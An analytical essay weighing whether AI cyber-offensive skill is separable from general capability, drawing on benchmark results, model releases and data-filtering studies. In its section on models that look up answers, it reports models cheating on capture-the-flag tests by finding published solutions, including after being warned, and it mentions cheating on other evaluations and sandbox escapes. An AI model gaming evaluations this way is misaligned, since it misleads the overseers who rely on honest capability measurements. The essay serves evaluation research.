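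Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how misleading a correlation across a few similar models can be. Meta compared four open-weight models on WMDP-Cyber, the multiple-choice test, and on the 40 tasks of Cybench. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest knowledge score (70.5%) but solved the fewest tasks (7), while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest knowledge score (61.4%) and solved the most (11). The rank correlation is −0.95, probably because the four models are close together and a few tasks decided their order, rather than because security knowledge makes a model worse at the tasks.

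Comparing two tests on few shared models mostly adds noise to their correlation. With only five shared models, the minimum in Epoch AI's correlation matrix, two unrelated tests will show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

### Saturation

A saturated cyber test hides differences in cyber skill, which favours the view that cyber skill follows general capability. Saturated general tests have the opposite effect. If a general index no longer measures the progress of the newest models, those models will score higher than it predicts on every cyber test that isn't saturated. Their residuals on those tests will rise together and look like a separate cyber factor.

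A test can also stop separating models while its average score is far from 100%. *Capture the Flags* (2026) describes trial runs of several leading models on tasks from Cybench and a second collection, Intercode. All the models could reliably solve 21 tasks, and almost none solved the remaining tasks written in Python. Such a test can separate strong models from weak ones, but it gives almost no information about which of two strong models is better.

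### Models that look up the answer

A model can pass a capture-the-flag task without solving it, for example by finding a published solution. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode, measured how often this happens. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with web search available. Each model tried the tasks once with no rule about cheating, once with an instruction to solve them legitimately, and once with a strict warning that listed prohibited actions.

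That gave 1,518 records. An AI judge read each one, a program searched it for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Without any rule, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of records and in 3.4% of successful ones.

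The table shows results for six of the models, out of 23 tasks.

| Model | Passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, strict warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

The results of Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that reporting only clean passes, as they recommend, would overcorrect when models are free to search. They counted a search for the competition's name as cheating even if it found no solution, and a model that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out. Under the strict warning, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11, but total passes fell only from 210 to 185. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes with no rule and 20 under the milder instruction.

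Cheating has little effect on the order of the models when they are very different, but it could matter a great deal among similar ones. In the published results, raw passes with no rule correlate at 0.93 with clean passes under the strict warning across all 22 models, but at only 0.52 among the 12 models with 7 to 14 raw passes. Chance also contributes to the lower correlation, since Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23.

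Skill and the tendency to cheat showed no systematic relationship across the models tested. Cheating on cyber tests therefore adds differences in scores that are unrelated to skill, which weakens the correlation with general scores and makes cyber skill look more separate than it is. A model that habitually looks up answers would also score higher than its general capability predicts on every published set of capture-the-flag tasks, and this pattern would look like a separate cyber factor.

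But models take shortcuts on other tests too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an analysis that flagged 18 to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro because the model had exploited the project's version history. If the same models cheat on both coding and security tests, their scores on both will rise together, making cyber skill seem to follow general capability more closely than it does.

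### Refusals counted as failures

Cyber tests usually count a refusal as a failure, although it isn't evidence about skill. Suppose two models could each solve 60% of the tasks on any cyber test, but one refuses a quarter of all security requests. That model will score about 45% on every cyber test and do as well as the other on everything else. Its cyber residuals will be about 15 points lower than the other model's, the same pattern a weak cyber factor would produce. If the most capable models also refuse most often, the correlation between general and cyber scores will fall as well.

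Some refusals are hard to spot. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a task instead of attempting it. Meta thinks this may help explain why the model solved none of the eight hard Cybench tasks. The effect was probably small, since each of the other three models solved only one.

Kouremetis and colleagues excluded a more extreme run, in which Grok 4.20 was given the milder instruction. It ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages, and in 13 it used no tools. If they had counted this run, the model would have seemed to lose almost all of its cyber skill, though it passed five tasks with no rule and four under the strict warning.

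### Agent software, attempts and token budgets

The software around a model, often called the harness, determines which tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work it can see, and when it must stop. Meta gave its four models only two basic tools and warns that this may understate their skill. If developers test their own models with better software than outsiders use, those models will appear unusually good at whatever the developers tested. This makes cyber skill look more separate from general capability when the cyber scores come from a better setup than the general scores.

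Scores also depend on how many answers a model may submit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit more answers after their first. Under the most generous scoring, which required only one correct submission, scores rose by 14 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on FrontierMath. Comparing a cyber test that allows many attempts with a coding test that allows one would therefore exaggerate cyber skill relative to coding skill.

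Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, has a particularly large effect on security test results. Testers usually limit it by setting a maximum number of tokens. On its two cyber ranges, AISI found that each tenfold increase in this token budget improved performance by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

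With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59% from a tenfold budget, it would complete about 15.6 steps. That gain would equal roughly a year of progress at the average rate over those 18 months. Two laboratories that test the same model with different budgets could easily disagree about whether it is ahead of the trend.

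McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared the effect of raising the token limit across subjects. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million. A tight token limit therefore lowers cyber scores more than software repair scores, and makes cyber look like a separate skill that improves more slowly.

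The contrast with coding is less clear for Terminal-Bench. Its limit rose by only 37%, and the resulting gain of 1.3 points corresponds to about 9 points for a tenfold increase. All six models McFadyen and colleagues ran on it were still improving at the limit. They suggest that the benefit of a higher limit depends on whether a task lets the model search, check its work and try again, as well as on the task's subject.

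### A better study

A study that avoided these problems would compare models of similar size, released within a few months of each other. It would include at least four unsaturated cyber tests, preferably with unpublished tasks so that models can't find solutions online, and a matching set of long coding tests with no security content. Every model would have the same harness, tools and number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched token budgets over a wide range, which would show whether any apparent cyber advantage disappears when all models have more tokens.

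The researchers would also need to keep refusals from distorting the scores. If they dropped a task only for the models that refused it, those models might be left with an easier test than the others. They could instead use versions without cyber safeguards, as AISI did on its hardest range, or drop any refused task for all models.

Evaluators should publish item-level scores, meaning the result of every attempt at every task, so that others can drop impossible tasks, find the tasks that separate models, and estimate noise from repeated runs. Records of what the agents did in each attempt matter too. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges and found that agents can reach the same hidden string in different ways. Challenges that benchmarks treat as equivalent can also require different skills. A single pass rate combines these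 skills, so it could hide whether there is one cyber factor or several.

Stanford AIMS's *NYU CTF Bench* already provides item-level results from 15 leaderboard submissions on 400 items, along with records of what the agents did. But 15 submissions are too few to establish a small factor. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation between the residuals on two tests, a study needs about 29 models if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3.

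Developers rarely release that many comparable models within a few months. A practical compromise would be to cover a longer period and control for both release date and size, much as Kearns did with size alone. The researchers could then check whether the cyber tests still have something in common that the coding tests do not share.

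## Can developers raise or hold back cyber skill without changing coding skill?

Correlations among finished models can't show what would happen if a developer changed only a model's security training. In an ideal experiment, a developer would copy a partly trained model, train one copy on security tasks and the other on unrelated tasks for the same length of time, then compare their coding and cyber scores. If only the cyber scores differed, the developer could change cyber skill separately from coding skill, even if the two correlate closely across other models.

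Commercial releases come closest to this experiment when a developer says it treated security differently in training. Anthropic says it tried to reduce cyber skill in one model and left security tasks out of the training of two others. OpenAI and Cisco have built models specifically for security work. Each release also changed other things, so none isolates the effect of treating security differently. They are still better evidence than a correlation, because we can predict from the developer's stated treatment of security whether cyber scores should rise or fall relative to other scores.

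### An attempt to reduce cyber skill

While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities more than its other capabilities, Bathgate reported in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. Anthropic released the model on 16 April 2026, nine days after Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.7 still improved at coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports a score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, where a model reproduces known flaws, the score was flat, going from 73.8% to 73.1%. With 1,507 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a drop that small.

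We can use Mythos Preview to estimate what Opus 4.7 would have scored on CyberGym if its cyber skill had kept pace with its coding skill. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro and 83.1% on CyberGym. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 covered about 45% of the distance from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If it had covered the same share on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78%, five points above its actual score. That shortfall is roughly three times the difference that chance would typically produce between two models on this test.

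A successful reduction would produce this result, but other explanations are possible. Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on cyber tests, so using it for comparison may set the expected score too high. Opus 4.7 also fell from 83.7% to 79.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, though Anthropic announced no attempt to reduce that skill, so a new model can evidently get worse on one test by accident. Anthropic said it had experimented with reducing cyber skill but did not say the experiment worked. CyberGym tests only whether a model can trigger a flaw, so its scores would not show a reduction that affected only exploit development.

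If Anthropic did hold down cyber skill in Opus 4.7, the effect was short-lived. Mowshowitz judged Opus 4.7's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6 (*Opus 4.7 Part 1*). Opus 4.8 followed six weeks later, and Mowshowitz found it better at cyber than Opus 4.7 (*Claude Opus 4.8*).

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic left security tasks out of training for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but did not try to reduce the models' cyber skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvement. Leaving out these tasks is a weaker measure than filtering data, because the model could still learn about security from ordinary text and code.

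Opus 5 is a good comparison for Mythos 5 because their general scores are close. On Anthropic's version of the general index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% range 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). If general capability determined cyber skill, they should have had about the same cyber scores.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test covers both vulnerability discovery and exploit development, using about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model receives a fully patched program and must find a flaw without hints about its location, then exploit it as far as it can. A crash earns 0.2, and taking control of what the program does earns 1.0. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%. Full control was rare for both models, but Mythos 5 achieved it on 13 targets and Opus 5 on only 4.

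The table adds Anthropic's other tests. In the Firefox 147 test, a model makes 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The last column shows Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any score above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
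| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 runs | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with full score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

On ExploitGym, Opus 5 scored close to Mythos 5 when each attempt was limited to two hours. Anthropic makes no such claim for the six-hour limit. Each model also judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so part of any difference in scores could come from how strictly each model judges.

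AISI, the UK institute, found no such gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges. The model completed the simulated corporate network in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with basic defences added, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On the industrial range, it completed more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview.

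These ranges contain outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An agent gets through them mainly by finding and linking these weaknesses, and rarely needs to build a new exploit for a difficult program. That would explain why Opus 5 kept up on the ranges but fell behind on Firefox. It would not explain why Opus 5 was well behind on CyScenarioBench, which, like the ranges, tests long operations. But Anthropic used only nine of that benchmark's challenges, so a few of them could account for much of the difference.

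### How each view reads the comparison

People who think cyber skill follows general capability can point to the first two columns. Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many targets as Opus 4.8, produced six times as many Firefox exploits, and completed 99 exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it trained neither model on cyber tasks. If so, general improvement was enough to produce one of the largest recorded gains in exploit development for models in this class.

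The next pair of columns gives some support to the view that cyber skill is partly separate. Opus 5 should match Mythos 5 based on general scores, but it falls short on every count of complete exploits. A separate cyber factor would produce shortfalls across several tests like this, although two models are far too few to establish one. The shortfalls nearly vanish on discovery and on AISI's ranges, so a factor that fitted this pattern would be narrower than cyber skill as a whole and closer to exploit development.

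Opus 5 shows no general weakness at long technical work that would account for its exploit results. Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on six long technical tasks with no security content, such as speeding up code and writing a compiler, and each model did better on three. On the harder version of a task to speed up language model training, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold improvement and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one. On the compiler task, Opus 5 passed 81% of the tests and Mythos 5 passed 85%.

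### Other explanations for the gap

The near tie in discovery may reflect a ceiling in the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, puts that model at 78.7% on the same OSS-Fuzz measure, slightly below both Mythos 5 and Opus 5, even though it clearly beat them at exploit development. All three models score between 78.7% and 80% despite their different cyber skills, so the remaining targets may have no flaw that a model can find in the time allowed. In that case, Mythos 5 could be better at finding flaws without the test showing it. The Firefox 147 test supplies the crashes, so it measures what a model does with a flaw after someone has found it. Anthropic nonetheless describes the models' similar rates of partial success on that test (87.2% and 90.0%) as similar skill at finding vulnerabilities.

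The gap at the top of OSS-Fuzz is also less certain than it looks, because two equally good models would still produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 about 5% of the time. The Firefox result, 131 against 221, is much harder to attribute to chance.

During these tests, Anthropic switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests, so they are unlikely to explain the results. Training can still make a model less likely to carry out such requests, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. A model trained this way might report a flaw but not exploit it, even if it could, which would produce this pattern.

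On ExploitBench, Anthropic gave each model five normal attempts at each task and five more with software that prompted it to continue if it stopped early. The prompting raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 flags to 10.14, and Mythos 5.1's from 11.80 to 12.61. If Opus 5 had been stopping early out of reluctance, it should have gained more than Mythos 5.1, so its smaller gain is partial evidence that it wasn't.

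Strict scoring accounts for some of the gap, because small differences at each step of an exploit compound. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 earned 6% fewer flags than Mythos 5 but produced 25% fewer complete exploits. But strict scoring can only enlarge an existing difference, and on the general index Opus 5 is level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead.

The index is imprecise enough that Mythos 5 could really be about 5 points ahead. For a 5-point lead to produce the gap on Firefox 147, that test would need a slope of about 0.39 on the item response curve. ARC-AGI, a steep test on Epoch AI's index, has a slope of 0.21. Assuming the two indices have similar scales, Firefox 147 would have to be an unusually steep test for measurement error and strict scoring together to explain the gap.

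*Firefox 147*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, shows that the test depends heavily on two easy bugs. Without them, Mythos Preview made at least partial progress in 85.2% of attempts but completed an exploit in only 4.4%. If the same two bugs account for most of the complete exploits by Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the gap between those models mainly reflects how reliably each one picked those bugs and completed the exploit.

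### Model size and the training of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 may also be better at exploits because it is larger than Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't publish model sizes, but the prices suggest a difference. Opus 5 sells for half the price of Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz says he thinks most tasks don't need whatever a model of Mythos's size adds. He thinks Opus 5 is weak in cyber offence and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

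A larger model can store more specialist knowledge, and exploit development requires detailed knowledge of particular programs. There are hints of this outside cyber. Mythos Preview recalled more obscure facts than Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder. In biology, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated tests, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. Opus 5 seems to have the same kind of shortfall in biology as in cyber, which could be due to its size or to withholding specialist training in both fields.

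SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic says it created the gap deliberately by not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. This explains the gap only if Mythos 5 was trained on such tasks. In its account of Opus 5's cyber tests, Anthropic describes how it trained Opus 5 but not how it trained Mythos 5.

The explanation is harder to accept because Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier written that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber capabilities either. Yet Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on what appears to be the same Firefox test, 50 more than Opus 5 did three months later. Opus 5's general index score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured up to then. If both statements about training are accurate, neither explicit cyber training nor a higher general score explains Mythos Preview's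 lead.

A lack of cyber training therefore can't fully explain Opus 5's shortfall. The Mythos models must have some other advantage, and size is the obvious candidate. Mythos 5 may also have had cyber training, which would be consistent with both of Anthropic's statements because they concern other models. Even a model that wasn't "explicitly" trained for cyber capabilities could have been trained on programming exercises that involve memory errors or debugging, which would help with exploits.

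This fits neither view well. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview supports the idea that cyber skill emerges from general improvement. But if the skill emerged less fully in an equally capable Opus 5 than in Mythos Preview, the general index misses something that matters for exploit development. This might be specialist knowledge that grows with model size. It would then be a real residual, but developers could not easily control it by choosing whether to train on security tasks.

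### Later Claude models

The Mythos 5.1 results repeat the comparison with newer general scores, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models.

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, September calculation | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with full score | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 runs | 221 | 131 | 245 |
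| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 runs | 132 | 99 | 222 |

Opus 5 scores between the two Mythos models on the general index but below both on every exploit measure. From the first Mythos model to the second, general and exploit scores both rose. The three general scores differ by much less than their margins of error, so their order may be wrong, but a difference of one or two index points is too small to explain the exploit gaps.

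Opus 5.5 caught up with Mythos 5.1 within a month. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 22 September, reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Opus 5.5 is in the same class as Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says it costs 40% less to run on typical work. It is therefore probably not much larger than Opus 5, which counts against the idea that only a Mythos-sized model can be this good at exploits.

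Anthropic's summary of the cyber results does not mention training, so how Opus 5.5 caught up is unclear. If Anthropic again left out cyber training, general improvement eventually produced the missing skill, and Opus 5's shortfall was only a delay. If Anthropic added cyber training, the case shows how quickly a developer can supply a skill that had lagged under general training.

Some of the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could also come from greater willingness to work on security tasks rather than greater skill. In agent tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and it refused malicious requests least often. Opus 5 had been the least cooperative with misuse.

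Mythos 5.2, released in November, offers less of a contrast because its cyber and general skills rose together. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reported that the model was better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Both views would predict this pattern for a model that improved in general.

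### Models built for security work

OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber on top of GPT-5.5 for specialised security work and released it only to verified defenders. Comparing the two models tests whether developers can raise cyber skill without changing coding skill. Since both models share a starting point, size and general training are unlikely to explain differences between them.

Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitGym it scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The gain over GPT-5.5 was larger on ExploitGym, even allowing for the fact that high scores have less room to rise. The odds of success rose by about 86% on ExploitGym and 32% on CyberGym. Specialisation therefore made a larger difference in exploit development, the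 skill in which Opus 5 fell short.

GPT-5.5-Cyber may score higher than GPT-5.5 because it refuses less, not because it is more skilled. To be useful, a model for verified defenders has to accept security requests that an ordinary model would decline. Refusals alone would explain the scores if GPT-5.5 had refused about 4% of the CyberGym tasks it could have solved and about 34% of the ExploitGym ones. A higher refusal rate on ExploitGym is plausible, because a request to build an exploit looks more dangerous than a request to reproduce a crash. One could tell from records of the attempts whether GPT-5.5 declined those tasks or tried them and failed.

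The test setup changed GPT-5.5's score by nearly as much as the gap between it and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks (13%) in the original ExploitGym study, but on almost 26% in the comparison with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The difference comes from test conditions, such as the time limit or the agent software, so comparing the two models is informative only if both had the same conditions.

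A real gain in GPT-5.5-Cyber's cyber skill would show that cyber and coding skill are separable only if its coding skill stayed the same. If training on exploits also made the model better at ordinary debugging, OpenAI would have improved an ability that both tasks share. Comparing its scores on long coding tests with those of the ordinary GPT-5.5 would settle this. AISI's view of GPT-5.5 points towards a shared ability. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI regards such skill as increasingly a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder.

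Foundation-Sec-8B, a smaller model from Cisco, allows a clearer comparison. Cisco made it by training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B further on security text. By Cisco's figures, the model gained about 3 percentage points on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about cyber threats and about 9 on a test of classifying software weaknesses from their descriptions. It lost about 2 points on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge. Refusals probably don't explain these changes, because the questions ask for facts and classifications rather than help with an attack.

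Foundation-Sec-8B shows that a developer can raise a model's security knowledge while its general knowledge stays almost the same or falls slightly. But the gains are modest and are in knowledge that defenders use, rather than in skill at finding or exploiting flaws. A gain from adding security text also doesn't imply an equal loss from leaving such text out.

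## Would a separate cyber factor be something data filtering could remove?

If cyber skill is partly separate from general capability, it seems that a developer could leave it out by removing security material from the training data. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Cyber tests share a factor that general capability does not explain.
2. The factor comes from training material that developers can identify.
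3. This material is in the data they filter, usually the pretraining data (the large body of text and code from which a model first learns to predict text).
4. Removing it leaves ordinary coding skill intact.
5. The model cannot make up the loss by reasoning, or by reading documents that someone supplies while it works.

The evidence from existing models doesn't settle whether a separate cyber factor exists. Proving that it does would support the case for filtering less than it seems, because filtering can fail even if there is such a factor and doesn't need one to work.

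### Differences between models and the level they share

Factor analysis explains differences between models' scores, not their overall level. If every model was trained on the same security text, that text can't explain any of those differences, however much the scores depend on it.

Suppose four models have general capability scores of 140, 145, 150 and 155 on an index like Epoch AI's, and all were trained on the same security text. On one cyber test, that training helps each model as much as 15 extra index points would. The test has a slope of 0.10 and a difficulty of 165 for models not trained on the text, so its effective difficulty for these four is 150.

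| General capability | Actual score | Predicted score | Residual | Score without the security text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 27% | 0 | 8% |
| 145 | 38% | 38% | 0 | 12% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 18% |
| 155 | 62% | 62% | 0 | 27% |

An analyst who fitted the curve to the actual scores would estimate a difficulty of 150 and find no residuals. If the text helped equally on other cyber tests, they would show no residuals either, and there would be no cyber factor. Yet removing the text would cut the strongest model's score from 62% to 27%. If only some developers removed it, their models would score below the curve on every cyber test, and a cyber factor would appear.

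Conversely, a clear cyber factor can come from a source that data filtering would not remove. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If only some developers trained their models this way on security tasks, those models would probably score higher on several cyber tests than their general capability predicts. Filtering the pretraining data would not remove this later training, but it might make it less effective, because there are no successes to strengthen if the model knows too little to complete any of the tasks.

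Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that security suits reinforcement learning because an exploit either triggers the vulnerability or fails, which makes success easy to measure. In February 2026, they still described reinforcement learning for security as underexplored.

Four cases are possible, depending on whether the scores contain a separate cyber factor and whether the skill comes from training data that a filter could remove.

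| Cyber factor? | Removable source? | Example | What it implies for filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Some models have read much more security text than others | Filtering should lower cyber skill and spare most other skills |
| Yes | No | Some models practised security tasks after pretraining | Filtering leaves most of the advantage, so developers must change the later training |
| No | Yes | All models have read the same security text | Filtering should lower cyber skill, even though the scores gave no sign of it |
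| No | No | Cyber skill is ordinary reasoning and coding applied to security | Filtering does little unless it also removes what ordinary coding depends on |

### Finding the material

Security text is easy to find in bulk. *RedSage* (2026) searched FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text, for material to train a security model. Its filter selected about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the collection. A developer could delete that much and still have plenty of text for training.

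But the RedSage team wanted good examples and didn't need to find all of them, whereas a developer trying to remove a skill has to find nearly every one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that models can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated documents. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English text. Security advice may be scattered in the same way through manuals, forum threads and code comments.

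In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered text from four fields, including cybersecurity, out of language models' training data. In one experiment, half of the data had no labels, and the filter let all of it through. The resulting model predicted text from the four fields as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. An alternative method, which is designed to store what the model learns about each field in its own removable part of the network, lowered that figure to 60%.

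Some of the material that builds cyber skill isn't in the pretraining data. *CyberFactory* (2026) turned public records of past vulnerabilities into training examples that a program could check, then used them to train an open-weight model from the Qwen 3.5 family. This raised the model's CyberGym score from 29.6% to 58.1% with a one-hour limit. With the same agent software, the trained model beat GLM-5.2 by 14.8 points. Filtering Qwen's pretraining data would have left all of these examples available. However, the original model had presumably been trained on plenty of security text, so the experiment doesn't show that later training can replace what a filter removes.

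Anthropic says any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5, as in Opus 5, probably emerged from general capabilities rather than targeted training. If so, any source that filtering could remove would have to be in the model's ordinary training data.

### What filtering removed in biology and medicine

The most extensive public test of filtering out dangerous knowledge was in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data without documents related to biological threats.

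O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main training stage and 9% in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. A milder version for the final stage passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

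O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so a model can score well without knowing the subject. They therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

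On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though by less than circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how an already trained model processes hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated capabilities, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

Filtering removed much of the hazardous biology knowledge with no visible loss of general capability, even though Ren and colleagues had found that such knowledge correlated with general capability about as strongly as security knowledge did. A correlation like this is therefore a poor guide to what filtering can remove without harming general capability.

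The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on hazardous biology text, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by methods applied after training. Circuit breaking, one of those methods, soon stopped working even when the further training used harmless encyclopaedia articles.

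Rathi and Radford tested filtering on medical knowledge, comparing the removal of individual tokens with the removal of whole documents. With token removal, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

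Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering much less durable. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model with about one billion parameters. After fine-tuning on just 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. It needed about 2.1 million tokens when they had also trained it, at intervals during pretraining, to get worse at predicting some of the removed text.

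The contrast with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* may come largely from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up the papers' style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to specific questions. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information may not be the only reason the *Deep Ignorance* models relearn slowly, because the arrangement of a model's parameters also affects how fast it relearns.

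### From biology to cyber

Roland and colleagues ran the closest published test on cyber. Their cybersecurity material was research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The other three fields were virology, nuclear physics and programs in Lisp, a less common programming language. The researchers kept general web text, other research papers and 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code.

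When the labels were accurate, the filtered models predicted the retained text as well as an unfiltered model does after 99% of its training. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering reduced their performance more in the removed fields, but still only slightly in everything else. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more about specific fields.

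This is encouraging for filtering, but it is little evidence about offensive skill. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether they can find or exploit a flaw, and they mostly averaged cybersecurity with the other removed fields. Lisp is also easy to recognise from its notation, whereas attack code is often written in the same language as the program it targets. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no way to cleanly separate an unwanted capability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

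The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. For example, a programmer has to recognise a memory error to fix it. Removing every discussion of such errors from the training data could therefore make a model worse at ordinary debugging, a skill developers want to keep.

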